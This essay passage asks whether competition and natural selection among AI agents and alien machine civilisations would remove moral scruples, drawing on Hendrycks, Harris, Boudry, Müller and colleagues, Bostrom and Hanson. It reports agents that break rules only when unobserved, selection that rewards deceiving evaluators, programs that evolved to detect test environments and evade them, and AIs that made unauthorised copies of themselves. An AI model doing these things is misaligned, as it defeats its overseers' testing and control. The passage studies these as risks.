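Hendrycks bases his first premise on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. AI agents would meet all three. Companies would adapt agents to different jobs and give them different rules. Companies with poor agents would copy better ones from rivals, and the agents that did best would spread.

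Competition would also weaken human control. In the story Hendrycks tells, people check an agent's work carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. They give it vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse lose to those that don't. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and the original programmers' intentions matter less and less.

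Hendrycks's main example for the second premise compares an agent that follows the rule "don't break the law" with one that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when this helps it and nobody will notice. So it should do better on average, and its owners should prosper, even if nobody intends this result. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

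But extra options are an advantage only if the gains from using them outweigh the losses. Suppose that lawbreaking lets an agent leave 5% more copies a year, and that the authorities delete every lawbreaker they catch. Law-abiding agents then do better as long as the authorities catch more than about 4.8% of lawbreakers each year. Hendrycks worries about agents that would break the law only when they were sure to get away with it. These would do better than both law-abiding agents and habitual lawbreakers, by an amount that depends on how often such chances arise.

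Hendrycks also argues that selection on AIs would be fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could fit into a human lifetime. A program can be copied in seconds, but selection can't favour the better of two agents until their results differ, which may take weeks if their job is to run advertising campaigns. At one generation a month, there would be fewer than a thousand generations in a human lifetime. Agents whose success depends only on computation could go through generations much faster.

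### Models of selection among machines

The economist Tyler Cowen has complained that people who predict disaster from AI rarely put their arguments into a formal model that others can examine. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) offers such a model for Hendrycks's subject, the evolution of AIs. It begins with the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 theorem that, without mutation, the average fitness of a population rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. For example, if half the population leaves two copies each and the other half leaves three, the average is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the average in the next generation is 2.6. Mutation can cancel this gain, because most mutations are harmful.

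In Harris's model, AIs design their successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get. That amount is the program's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, since no program ever appears twice. Fitness needn't rise in this model, and it can fall towards zero if each program designs a slightly worse one. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. A program that leaves three copies, each of which starts a line with one copy per generation, has three descendants in the tenth generation, while a program that leaves two copies, and whose descendants each leave two, has 1,024.

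Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Under these conditions, fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable design can have. Exact copying helps make selection effective in his model because it keeps a good design from being lost in the next round of changes.

The consequences for the makers depend on what they reward. If they judge programs by how good they seem, and deception adds to the score a program earns through ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Harris's analysis supports Hendrycks's fear that competition could breed deceptive machines, but only where the breeders can be fooled. It provides little evidence about machines that have outlived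 their makers, because Harris assumes that humans control the computing power and leaves out communication between AIs.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI (2026)* discusses how fast selection could act on AIs. In one of its examples, six types of AI start out equally common, and the one with the fastest long-run growth comes to dominate over 200 AI generations. Selection may take many human generations if that type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. The behaviour of early AIs could therefore be a poor guide to what selection will eventually sustain. If one AI in a million belonged to a type that left 1% more copies than the rest, that type would need about 1,400 generations to become the majority. That is less than four years if a generation lasts a day, and 1,400 years if it lasts a year. After 500 generations, the type would still make up less than 0.02% of the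 population.

### Domesticated and feral machines

Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs could meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions are loose enough to cover dog breeding too. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition that includes breeding and then draws conclusions that are true only of blind selection in the wild.

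They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. A typical case in nature has small random changes, accurate copying, and traits that come from a few parents. AI development differs in most of these respects. Engineers make large changes on purpose, and companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a system's traits can come from many sources. The biggest difference is that people with foresight choose which systems to keep.

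Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. An animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it has gone back to breeding without them. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Today's AIs are domesticated, since no system produces its own successor by competing in the wild. They could still be dangerous. People breed some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select the deadliest machines while keeping full control of their reproduction.

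Competition between breeders doesn't have to favour dangerous machines either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it, and accidents ruin reputations. Boudry and Friederich say the same of nuclear power. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than a reactor and its designers understand less about how it works inside. They reply that farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. This sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, they concede, but the farmers' selection wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness.

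Boudry and Friederich argue that a clever AI that pretended to be docile until it escaped from its breeders would already have to be selfish, so its plan can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, AIs would have to grow slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. Harris's model suggests one way this could happen without any program planning it. If deception raises a program's score with the judges, each generation can be a little more deceptive than the last.

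They agree with Hendrycks that machines which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time, energy and money would be a grave danger. But they doubt that very intelligent machines would let blind evolution shape them, since such machines could plan their own development. This argument works for one machine, or for a group that acts together, but it is much weaker for a thousand independent machines. Each could plan its own successors perfectly and still have no control over the other 999, and the machines whose plans produced the most copies would become the most common.

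The feral case matters most for alien machines. Domestication explains how machines might behave while their makers are in charge, but a machine civilization that lasted a billion years would probably spend nearly all of that time without its makers in charge. If the makers had a 0.1% chance of losing control in any century, they would keep it for 100,000 years on average, which is a ten-thousandth of a billion years. Breeding might still have a lasting effect, because machines that started out docile would have less reason to compete once nobody controlled them.

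### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They mean AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the standards and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think evolvable AI may emerge soon. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they add that it could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, so it wouldn't have to wait for useful mutations.

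In digital evolution experiments, which researchers have run for decades, programs copy themselves inside a computer. One of the best known is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He placed a self-copying program of 80 instructions in a simulated computer, let copying errors occur, and had the system delete old and faulty programs when space ran out. Parasitic programs soon appeared. Some were only 45 instructions long and couldn't copy themselves alone, so they used their neighbours' copying instructions. Other programs then evolved resistance to them. Ray hadn't written the parasites or the defences, and none of these programs was intelligent.

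A later experiment shows how breeding can go wrong. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who worked with a similar system called Avida, wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Without any intention to deceive him, the programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, so they passed the test and went on copying quickly everywhere else. Ofria chose the rule for which programs could reproduce, but selection still favoured those that got around it.

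In the spring of 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argued that imperfect control of reproduction favours copies that escape it. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* compares this with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. Suppose that one copy in a million has an inherited trait that hides it from a deletion program. If an operator tries to delete ten million copies, about ten will survive, all with the trait. This is why the three authors want central human control of AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. The argument depends on the survivors being able to find hardware and copy themselves, since they would otherwise stay hidden but not evolve.

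Boudry answered in May. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he agrees that evolution deserves more attention in debates about AI and treats the breeder scenario as another name for domestication, but he thinks the feral stage is further off than the paper suggests. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he notes that many of the paper's examples from current AI development, such as repeatedly varying and selecting prompts or whole models, fit the breeder scenario, because people set the tests and control reproduction at every stage.

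Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can fail even when people stay in control. Breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks and its breeders test it on 100,000, there is a 90% chance that they see no failure. If they then use it for a billion tasks, they should expect about a thousand failures.

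Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves there. They acknowledge that this behaviour didn't come from evolution. But it removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario, the need for a human to do the copying. For natural selection to act, the copies would also have to differ in ways that they passed on and that affected how many further copies they made. A program that copied itself perfectly onto a thousand computers would cause serious trouble, but natural selection couldn't act on the copies because they would all be identical.

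The two sides therefore agree on most of the theory and disagree about how close we are to losing control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to assess both what a model can do and how evolvable the whole system around it is.

### Machines as part of their makers

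In all these arguments, machines and their makers reproduce separately. The biologist Paul Rainey considers what would happen if they reproduced together. Evolution has combined independent units several times, as when free-living microbes merged into complex cells and single cells formed animals and plants. Each time, natural selection began to act on the combination, and the parts lost much of their independence. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes three ways in which humans and AI might form such a combination.

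In the first scenario, AI systems last for a long time and shape human life but don't reproduce. He thinks today's large language models roughly fit this, since companies retrain and update them. These systems could change which people have the most children, but only the humans would evolve by natural selection. In the second, AIs reproduce and evolve by themselves and then enter a partnership with humans, as two species sometimes do. In the third, AI becomes part of what children inherit.

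The third is the most unusual, and it requires no change to human genes. Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* had already proposed a simple mechanism, in which parents' AIs are copied to devices that their children inherit. Each child would start life with an AI that carried what the parents' AI had learned. Families with more useful AIs might have more children, who would pass the AIs on in turn. Natural selection would act on the pair of human and machine, and over many generations each might become unable to live without the other.

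Rainey warns that the biological partner might not end up in charge. The complex cell formed when one microbe took in another. The first gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the second became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they built the machines. Selection on the pair would favour whichever arrangement produced the most new pairs, regardless of which partner came first.

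This route works only if families have different AIs and pass them on to their children. At present, hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, which companies replace every few months. If every child gets the latest model from the same company, the AIs add no inherited differences between families for selection to act on. Even with inherited AIs, selection on families would be slow. If one family in a thousand were of a kind that left 1% more descendants per generation than the others, that kind would need about 700 generations, or some 17,000 years, to become the majority. The AIs could go through thousands of redesigns in that time.

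Natural selection might act on businesses sooner than on machines. Rainey suggests that a company could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI, then copy the AI to a new site, where it would recruit new people. The new company would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the companies that produced the most offspring like themselves. People would keep their jobs if they fitted in with the AI's routines.

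An alien species that followed either path would be a hybrid as long as its living members still did some of the thinking. Selection would then favour neither machines nor biological minds as such, and a machine that drove out its biological partner would destroy its own means of reproduction. This would protect the partner only as long as the machine needed it. If machines could eventually do everything the living members did, using fewer resources, selection among the hybrids might favour those with a smaller and smaller living part.

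## Whether competition would remove moral scruples

Natural selection could act on machines for a billion years without changing their morals, if their morals made no difference to how many copies they left. The scruples claim therefore needs more than selection. It depends on four premises about machines and their lineages (a lineage is a machine and all its descendants):

1. Machines start with some of their makers' scruples.
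2. Scruples cost resources, so a lineage that keeps them does worse than one that doesn't.
3. Lineages differ in their scruples and pass the differences on.
4. The competition lasts long enough for the differences to add up.

The fourth premise depends on whether anyone could end the competition. The first three can fail even if nobody can.

### The scruples machines would start with

Unlike an upload, a machine designed from scratch would start with only the scruples its engineers managed to give it. Schneider warns in Nautilus that moral principles are hard to program in a foolproof way, and that a superintelligence could rewrite them anyway. In a comment on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a 2023 essay by Jim Buhler about which values spread through space, one reader suggests that some spacefaring civilizations are AIs that never shared their makers' values and might want almost anything.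 Such AIs could be ruthless from the start, so their ruthlessness wouldn't be evidence that competition between machines removes scruples.

The makers who send machines to the stars may also be unusual members of their species. Scharf (2019), in *Galactic Extremism*, notes that lack of room did not drive Genghis Khan or the Romans to build empires. He suggests that the drive to expand may always come from things like extremism or threats to a species' existence rather than simple growth, since some minds will be "more ruthless, more hellbent on an idea or principle" than others. If one person in a hundred were a zealot, and zealots were a thousand times as likely to leave, about 91% of the colonists would be zealots. Scharf doesn't claim that extremists are the likeliest colonists, and he stresses that we know nothing about how aliens think. Zealots can also have strong scruples. A religious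 order that crossed the galaxy to preach mercy would be extreme, but its machines might follow its moral rules more strictly than other machines followed theirs.

Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argued the opposite in 1983. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), quotes their argument that aggressive civilizations don't survive long once they have apocalyptic weapons. The civilizations that last long enough to colonize the galaxy would therefore be the least likely to conquer it. But this shows at most that the survivors avoid war at home. A planet could be peaceful because its nations respected each other, or because one empire had crushed all the others. Such an empire might treat aliens the way it had treated its neighbours.

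### What a scruple costs

A lineage that refuses to build on inhabited planets has fewer places to build. Suppose that a scruple slows a lineage's growth by a fraction c. While a rival without the scruple doubles n times, the scrupulous lineage doubles only (1 − c)·n times. If they started out equal, the rival is then ahead by a factor of

2^n / 2^((1 − c)·n) = 2^(c·n)

Growing from one star to the galaxy's 100 billion takes about 37 doublings.

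| Growth lost to the scruple (c) | Rival's lead after 37 doublings | Scrupulous lineage's share at that point | Rival's lead after 10,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 times | 49% | About 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1.3 times | 44% | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ times |
| 10% | 13 times | 7% | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times |
| 50% | 370,000 times | 0.0003% | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times |

While the galaxy is filling up, a scruple that slows a lineage's growth by 1% hardly matters, but one that halves growth leaves the lineage far behind. A lineage would run out of stars after 37 doublings, so the last column, for 10,000 doublings, describes what happens once the galaxy is full. Old colonies fail, and if faster-growing lineages fill more of the vacancies, their share keeps rising while the total number of colonies stays the same. If one doubling takes 10,000 years, the equivalent of 10,000 doublings takes 100 million years.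 By then a scruple that slows growth by 1% would have died out, because a rival's lead of 10³⁰ to 1 would leave the scrupulous lineage with far less than one star.

Colonists can't keep doubling their numbers if ships are too slow to reach new stars in time. A lineage expanding by itself then fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to the cube of its speed, so one that is 1% slower than its rival fills 0.99³, or about 97%, of the rival's volume. Hanson makes the same calculation for a second wave of colonists following a first, and finds that it has to travel at about 79% of the first wave's speed to cover half the volume.

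This mild result holds only if the lineages start far apart. Suppose that two lineages start at the same time from stars ten light years apart, that each star goes to whoever arrives first, and that ships can fly past stars their rivals hold. If one lineage is 1% slower, it gets only a ball of space about 1,000 light years across, roughly a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's disc. The faster lineage goes round it and takes the rest. If they start 9,000 light years apart, they split the galaxy almost evenly, because the faster one has no time to get round the other. A small handicap is therefore much more dangerous in a race between lineages from the same planet than between separate civilizations.

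Many moral goals would barely slow a ship. Buhler cites an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who compares colonists who want to fill the universe with happy people to those who only want to spread. The first group can expand at almost full speed, take as much territory as the second, and start making people happy once there is nowhere left to go. The instruction to do so might fill a thousand pages, which would take up only about two megabytes of memory.

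Shulman's argument works only for goals that can wait. Some restraints, such as a rule against dismantling a living planet for parts, apply during the race, so a lineage that suspends them until the race ends breaks them in the cases that matter.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Even a scruple that takes few resources is hard for a machine to keep if it has none to spare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how that could happen in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. No economy could keep up, because even a civilization expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than a population that kept doubling. Average income would fall until most uploads could barely pay to exist, and those that spent time or money on anything other than work and copying would leave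 fewer copies.

People today aren't under this pressure. Bostrom says we live in an "evolutionary disequilibrium", with desires that no longer maximise the number of our descendants. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. But he also mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have averaged nine children each. Suppose such a group began as one in 10,000 of a population in which all other couples had two children. If all the group's children kept up the custom, it would be the majority after seven generations.

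Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could end badly. In the first, uploads hire specialised software for arithmetic, for language and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Uploads that hand over more of their thinking work more efficiently and outproduce those that hand over less. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only software modules that trade with each other. If none of these modules is conscious, the society could be rich and technically brilliant without anyone there to enjoy it.

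In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but their lives contain only work. Humour, love, sport, music and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will do so in the future. The fittest life might consist of dull, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Both scenarios apply to scruples, though neither is mainly about them, because the mechanism is the same. When something we value is a slight disadvantage, those who do without it copy themselves faster, and it becomes rare. Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution leads to better things. He doesn't claim that either scenario will happen, and says we have no strong reason to think that the conditions for them will or won't hold.

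Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group might lose its resources and die out, or it might survive as a shrinking share of the total. If a scrupulous lineage kept its 1,000 stars forever while its rivals grew from 1,000 stars to 100 billion, its share of the settled galaxy would fall from half to one part in 100 million. The lineage would still have its scruples, but a visitor would almost certainly meet machines that had none. Bostrom doubts that the smaller group could protect its property indefinitely. Even if it could, he would regard the outcome as a disaster because so many resources went to its rivals.

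### Hanson's frontier

Hanson's model describes a place where colonists really would have nothing to spare. A ship, which he calls a seed, lands at an unoccupied star, and a colony grows there until it can launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R / (C·A)

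where R is the colony's resources after it has paid for its launching equipment, C is the cost of one more seed, and A is the number of seeds that have to set out for one to survive the trip.

If G were 2 for colonies at the front of the wave, some of them could launch sooner, or send faster seeds that failed more often, and still establish at least one new colony each. They would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until no colony there can give up any more growth for speed, at which point G is 1. A colony at the front might then launch 1,000 seeds and lose 999 of them on the way.

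This makes a front-line colony extremely sensitive to any diversion of resources. If every colony in a lineage spends 1% of its resources on something other than seeds, each launches 990 seeds and founds 0.99 colonies on average. After 500 generations, less than 1% of the lineage's original numbers are left at the front. The lineage could stop the decline by moving more slowly, but then it would fall behind.

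Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, describes colonists at the frontier who use up each star's best resources as fast as they can and ignore what happens to it afterwards. They aren't especially cruel. Attacking an occupied star takes more resources than it gains, because even a moderately developed colony needs fewer resources to defend itself than invaders need to reach it. Hanson thinks the colonists could find nobility and happiness in their lives, but they would show no restraint toward anything that slowed them down, including a species at an undeveloped star that couldn't defend itself.

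But most of the settled galaxy would be far behind the front. If the wave had spread 10,000 light years from its origin, a front 100 light years thick would contain about 3% of the settled volume. In his 1998 paper, Hanson expected the few colonists left behind to hurry after the wave, but his later chapter allows for some who stay. Selection against staying is weak if few do so. After 500 generations, a lineage that left a thousandth of its resources behind at each star would still have about 61% as many members at the front as one that left nothing. The settlers who remain could hold their stars against newcomers. Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary", so they could include people with strong scruples. He adds that local selection might eventually favour some kinds of settlers over others.

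He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim, though people often cite his model as a general account of how advanced civilizations behave.

### Whether lineages would differ

Hanson writes that his approach needs enough stability of personality from one generation to the next, enough variation between personalities, and enough generations. Machines could easily have stable personalities, because they can copy themselves accurately. It's less clear that they would vary in their scruples and pass on the differences.

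The breeder's equation predicts how much selection would change machines' scruples. If the parents of the next generation differ from the population average by S, and a fraction h² of such differences is inherited, the average changes by h²·S. For example, if the machines that leave copies score two points below average on a 100-point scale of scruples, and their offspring inherit half of that difference, the next generation's average is one point lower. If scruples depend entirely on circumstances, so that machines are merciful only near rich stars, h² is zero and selection doesn't change the average, however badly merciful machines do.

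Buhler distinguishes two kinds of selection for values. Within a civilization, the agents whose values make them better at surviving, copying themselves and expanding end up with most of the resources. Between civilizations, those that care most about expansion end up with the most territory. He thinks selection within civilizations can shape values much more, unless a civilization gives all its machines the same values before it spreads and prevents any change. In that case, only selection between civilizations remains.

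This second kind of selection is more like a single sorting than an evolutionary process, because civilizations don't repeatedly produce new civilizations with slightly different morals. Their starting points also tend to be far apart, so small differences in speed matter little. Values would still make a big difference in extreme cases. A civilization that thought it had a duty to spread might get a billion planets, compared with just one for a civilization that thought it wrong to leave its home planet.

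Buhler considers his thesis trivially true in its basic form, since some values obviously encourage expansion more than others, but he is uncertain how strong the effect would be. One commenter thinks selection within our own civilization is fairly weak so far, because the people trying hardest to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more power-hungry than average. The commenter thinks strong selection would require many different agents to compete for a long time.

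Other differences between lineages could mask the disadvantage of a scruple. Suppose a scruple slows a lineage's growth by 1%, while differences in engines, luck and management typically change it by 10% in either direction. A scrupulous lineage would still outgrow an unscrupulous one about 47% of the time. This protection would shrink as technology matured, because machines can copy a rival's better engine without copying its values. Hanson assumes that after a million years almost everyone has the same technology. Values would then account for a larger share of the remaining differences in growth.

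### Consciousness as a parallel case

Besides moral restraint, selection might remove consciousness, which we also value. Schneider argues in Nautilus that the most intelligent systems may not be conscious. In humans, consciousness is associated with tasks that are new and need attention, while an experienced driver on a familiar road can manage largely without it. A superintelligence would already be an expert at everything, so it might be more efficient without consciousness. Its makers might also have avoided making it conscious from the start, since a company that sold robots with feelings could be accused of slavery.

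Schneider suggests that a conscious machine might recognise from its own experience that we have experiences too, and value us for that reason. A machine that lost consciousness to save energy could lose this reason for mercy, even if mercy itself had not put it at a disadvantage. But consciousness doesn't guarantee mercy, as human history shows, and a machine without feelings could still follow a rule against killing creatures that have them.

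The philosophers Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel give a reason to expect conscious aliens. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, they assume that at least a thousand species with sophisticated behaviour exist at some point in time, which is only one for every billion galaxies. We would be suspiciously special if we were the only conscious species among them, or if only a small minority were conscious and all of them shared our chemistry. They conclude that consciousness can arise in substantially different materials.

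This argument applies best to aliens that evolved. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should not presume a system is conscious if it was designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. This would include a machine that alien engineers had built to act like themselves, but might not include its descendants if they had developed on their own for millions of years.

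Whether selection would remove consciousness depends on whether being conscious puts a machine at a disadvantage. Nobody knows whether consciousness comes automatically with some kind of information processing that every intelligent machine needs. If it does, a machine can't save energy by giving it up. The disadvantage of a moral scruple is easier to estimate, because we can at least ask what the machine would have gained by acting against it.

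### Scruples that pay

Evolution on Earth has produced much cooperation, which is the best evidence that competition doesn't remove every scruple. Biologists have several explanations for this cooperation, and all of them could apply to machines.

Kinship is one reason competition can favour helping others. The biologist William Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when r·b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. For full siblings r is a half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For two identical copies of a machine r is 1, so any benefit greater than the cost is enough. Identical machines might therefore help each other as readily as the cells of one body do.

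Another explanation is reciprocity. If a favour leaves me one unit worse off and you three units better off, we both gain by trading favours, provided that the chance of meeting again after each meeting is more than one in three. Machines that live for a million years could meet very often. Distance would be a problem, because a machine 1,000 light years away can't return a favour for at least 1,000 years.

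Groups whose members trust each other can also outcompete groups whose members don't. Hanson expects this even on the ruthless frontier he describes. Colonists there might form what he calls threads, groups that work closely together over many generations and avoid sending two ships to the same star. But members of a thread would also work together to keep outsiders away. Competition between groups can therefore make machines kind to their own group but hostile to outsiders.

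A machine that keeps its promises only to win more business has no moral scruple about breaking them. But competition can still favour real honesty, because a machine that cheats whenever it thinks nobody will notice, like the agents that worry Hendrycks, will sometimes be caught and lose its partners. The table shows which scruples might survive competition, according to these explanations.

| Scruple | Why it might pay | When it stops paying |
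|---|---|---|
| Helping copies of oneself | They carry the same program | The copies have become different |
| Keeping promises to a trading partner | The partner can stop trading | The partner is about to leave or die |
| Not attacking an equal | War is expensive | One side gets much stronger |
| Sparing people who can't fight back | Others may be watching | Nobody sees, or nobody minds |
| Not creating workers that suffer | Contented workers may work better | Suffering makes them more productive |

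The first three protect partners and rivals, who can give something in return or do damage. The reasons for keeping the last two, which protect the powerless, are much weaker. Reputation might help, because a machine that destroyed a defenceless planet could frighten its allies, who might be defenceless themselves one day. But the allies could also decide that their weapons and treaties kept them safe.

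Bostrom discusses two abilities of advanced minds that would widen this gap. Because humans can't look inside each other's heads, someone who is kind to animals and strangers seems a safer business partner. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds could hire auditors to inspect each other, as banks already rely more on a borrower's accounts than on the borrower's expensive watch. A machine could then prove that it would keep one particular contract without being kind to anybody else.

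Minds like this might also commit themselves permanently to an alliance. Bostrom thinks this could let some of the less efficient agents, those that kept their consciousness and pleasures, survive a war over resources. They could make a deal with a coalition that needed their support, and the coalition couldn't break its promise after it won. Scrupulous machines could make the same kind of deal, but not a species with nothing to offer, such as humans facing a civilization a million years ahead of us.

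### Scruples that competition has already produced

The makers of these machines would themselves be products of competition, and competition does not always remove scruples. Natural selection has acted on our ancestors for more than three billion years, yet people still risk their lives for strangers and give money to protect whales.

Human sympathy probably evolved in small groups, where those we helped were usually relatives or neighbours who could help us later, and its extension to strangers and whales is probably a by-product. By-products can last for a very long time if evolution can't easily separate them from something useful. A machine that can edit its own program might do so quickly, keeping its loyalty to partners and deleting its concern for whales. Human scruples about the powerless have also been unreliable. People kept slaves for thousands of years, and today they kill around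 80 billion land animals a year for food.

A broader version of the argument applies to the builders of thinking machines anywhere in the universe. First one species has to dominate its planet, then one society has to lead in technology, and within it a few people or firms have to lead in building intelligent machines. Each stage rewards the ability to trade, share knowledge and trust others with important work. Machine builders on different planets might therefore resemble each other, and us, much more than the huge range of possible minds suggests.

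If so, the first premise becomes more plausible, because most machines would start with familiar norms such as honesty and fairness. The third premise becomes weaker for competition between civilizations, because there would be fewer differences for selection to act on. But the same stages also reward people who are determined to win, and success in business doesn't require mercy towards anyone who can't be a customer or a rival. The argument is also only about the makers, and gives no reason to think that their machines would keep the same scruples after a million years without their makers.

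### Naudé and the Dark Forest

The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced alien civilization we meet will probably be an artificial intelligence and will threaten our existence. His main argument is the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. In the novel, every civilization is like an armed hunter in a forest at night, who shoots whatever he meets because he can't know whether it is dangerous.

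The hypothesis assumes that civilizations can't be sure of each other's intentions, and that a weak civilization may suddenly become a strong one through a technological explosion. Naudé models this as a game in which Earth chooses whether to broadcast its existence. If it does, an alien civilization can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike is catastrophic for Earth but benefits the aliens by removing a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The aliens would therefore strike if Earth broadcast, so Earth's best choice is to stay quiet.

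The result follows from the payoffs. A reply is worth nothing in this game, so trade, knowledge and company have no value, and an attacker loses nothing by striking. Naudé mentions that an attacker might reveal its own position, but the game leaves this out. To include it, let g be what the attacker gains by removing the threat, p the chance that the strike leads to retaliation, and L the attacker's loss if it does. Striking is better than doing nothing only if g is greater than p·L. If the attacker would lose a thousand times as much as it stands to gain, a 0.1% chance of retaliation is enough to make striking no better than doing nothing.

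In a second version of the game, the aliens have discovered Earth and must decide what to do. Striking first looks sensible because the game assumes that Earth could destroy them if they do nothing, and that they know it. In reality, Earth can't destroy a civilization at another star, and machines that had spread to a thousand stars would be even harder to destroy.

The possibility of a technological explosion, in which a civilization becomes powerful very suddenly, also makes a pre-emptive attack risky. If aliens 1,000 light years away hear our broadcast and immediately send a weapon at a tenth of the speed of light, it arrives 11,000 years after we transmitted. By then we might have settled many other stars, and the attacker would have made an enemy that could strike back. A pre-emptive attack makes the most sense against close neighbours, or with weapons that travel at nearly the speed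 of light.

If such attacks usually succeeded, the second premise of the scruples claim would be much stronger. A lineage that refused to kill innocent civilizations could then be destroyed, a far greater loss than 1% of growth. But the Dark Forest argument is based on the unproven assumption that these dangers exist.

Naudé also argues that resources are finite and selection may favour civilizations that expand, so an alien machine might colonise Earth before we can expand ourselves. Even a machine that was indifferent to us, not hostile, might take the solar system's metals, and only a scruple about inhabited planets would stop it.

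Naudé acknowledges that both arguments may reflect human bias. Artificial minds might not see each other as threats or resources, and might prefer to cooperate or keep apart, because they didn't go through the evolution that made humans suspicious. This is plausible for a machine that has never had a rival, but one whose ancestors had competed with other machines for millions of years might have evolved the same suspicion.

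## Whether competition would go on without end

The fourth premise of the scruples claim is that competition lasts long enough for small differences between lineages to add up. How long that takes depends on how much a scruple slows growth. If half the machines in a full galaxy keep a scruple that slows growth by 1%, and a lineage with room to grow doubles in 10,000 years, the share that keep it falls to 1% in about 6.6 million years. But if only one star in a million has an inhabited planet, leaving those stars alone might slow growth by one part in a million. The same decline would then take 66 billion years, nearly five times the age of the universe. Scruples that barely slow growth could therefore survive even if competition never ended, but those that slow it much more would survive only if competition stopped or weakened.

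In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses how humanity might escape competition. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition makes the world develop "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over it. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more diseases. A compromise between the leading powers counts as a chosen future, even if it leaves all of them partly dissatisfied. So does a future with competition that people set up deliberately, such as elections.

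Competition seems weak enough today for countries to keep policies that hold back their economies. Assadi thinks many do so by restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He suspects that this freedom is temporary, partly because technology now changes too fast for competition to select the practices that suit it best. A machine civilization with mature technology might use the same methods for a billion years, which would leave plenty of time for that selection.

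He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. Machines with moral aims might also compete as hard as everyone else and act on their aims later.

### A single power

A singleton is a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a permanent alliance. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could redirect evolution. A country might tax ruthless machines and subsidise kinder ones, but if this cut its growth from 3% a year to 2%, a neighbour without the policy would have an economy more than two and a half times as large after a century. The country might abandon the policy long before that because it could foresee falling behind. A singleton could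 keep such a policy because it would have no neighbours to compete with.

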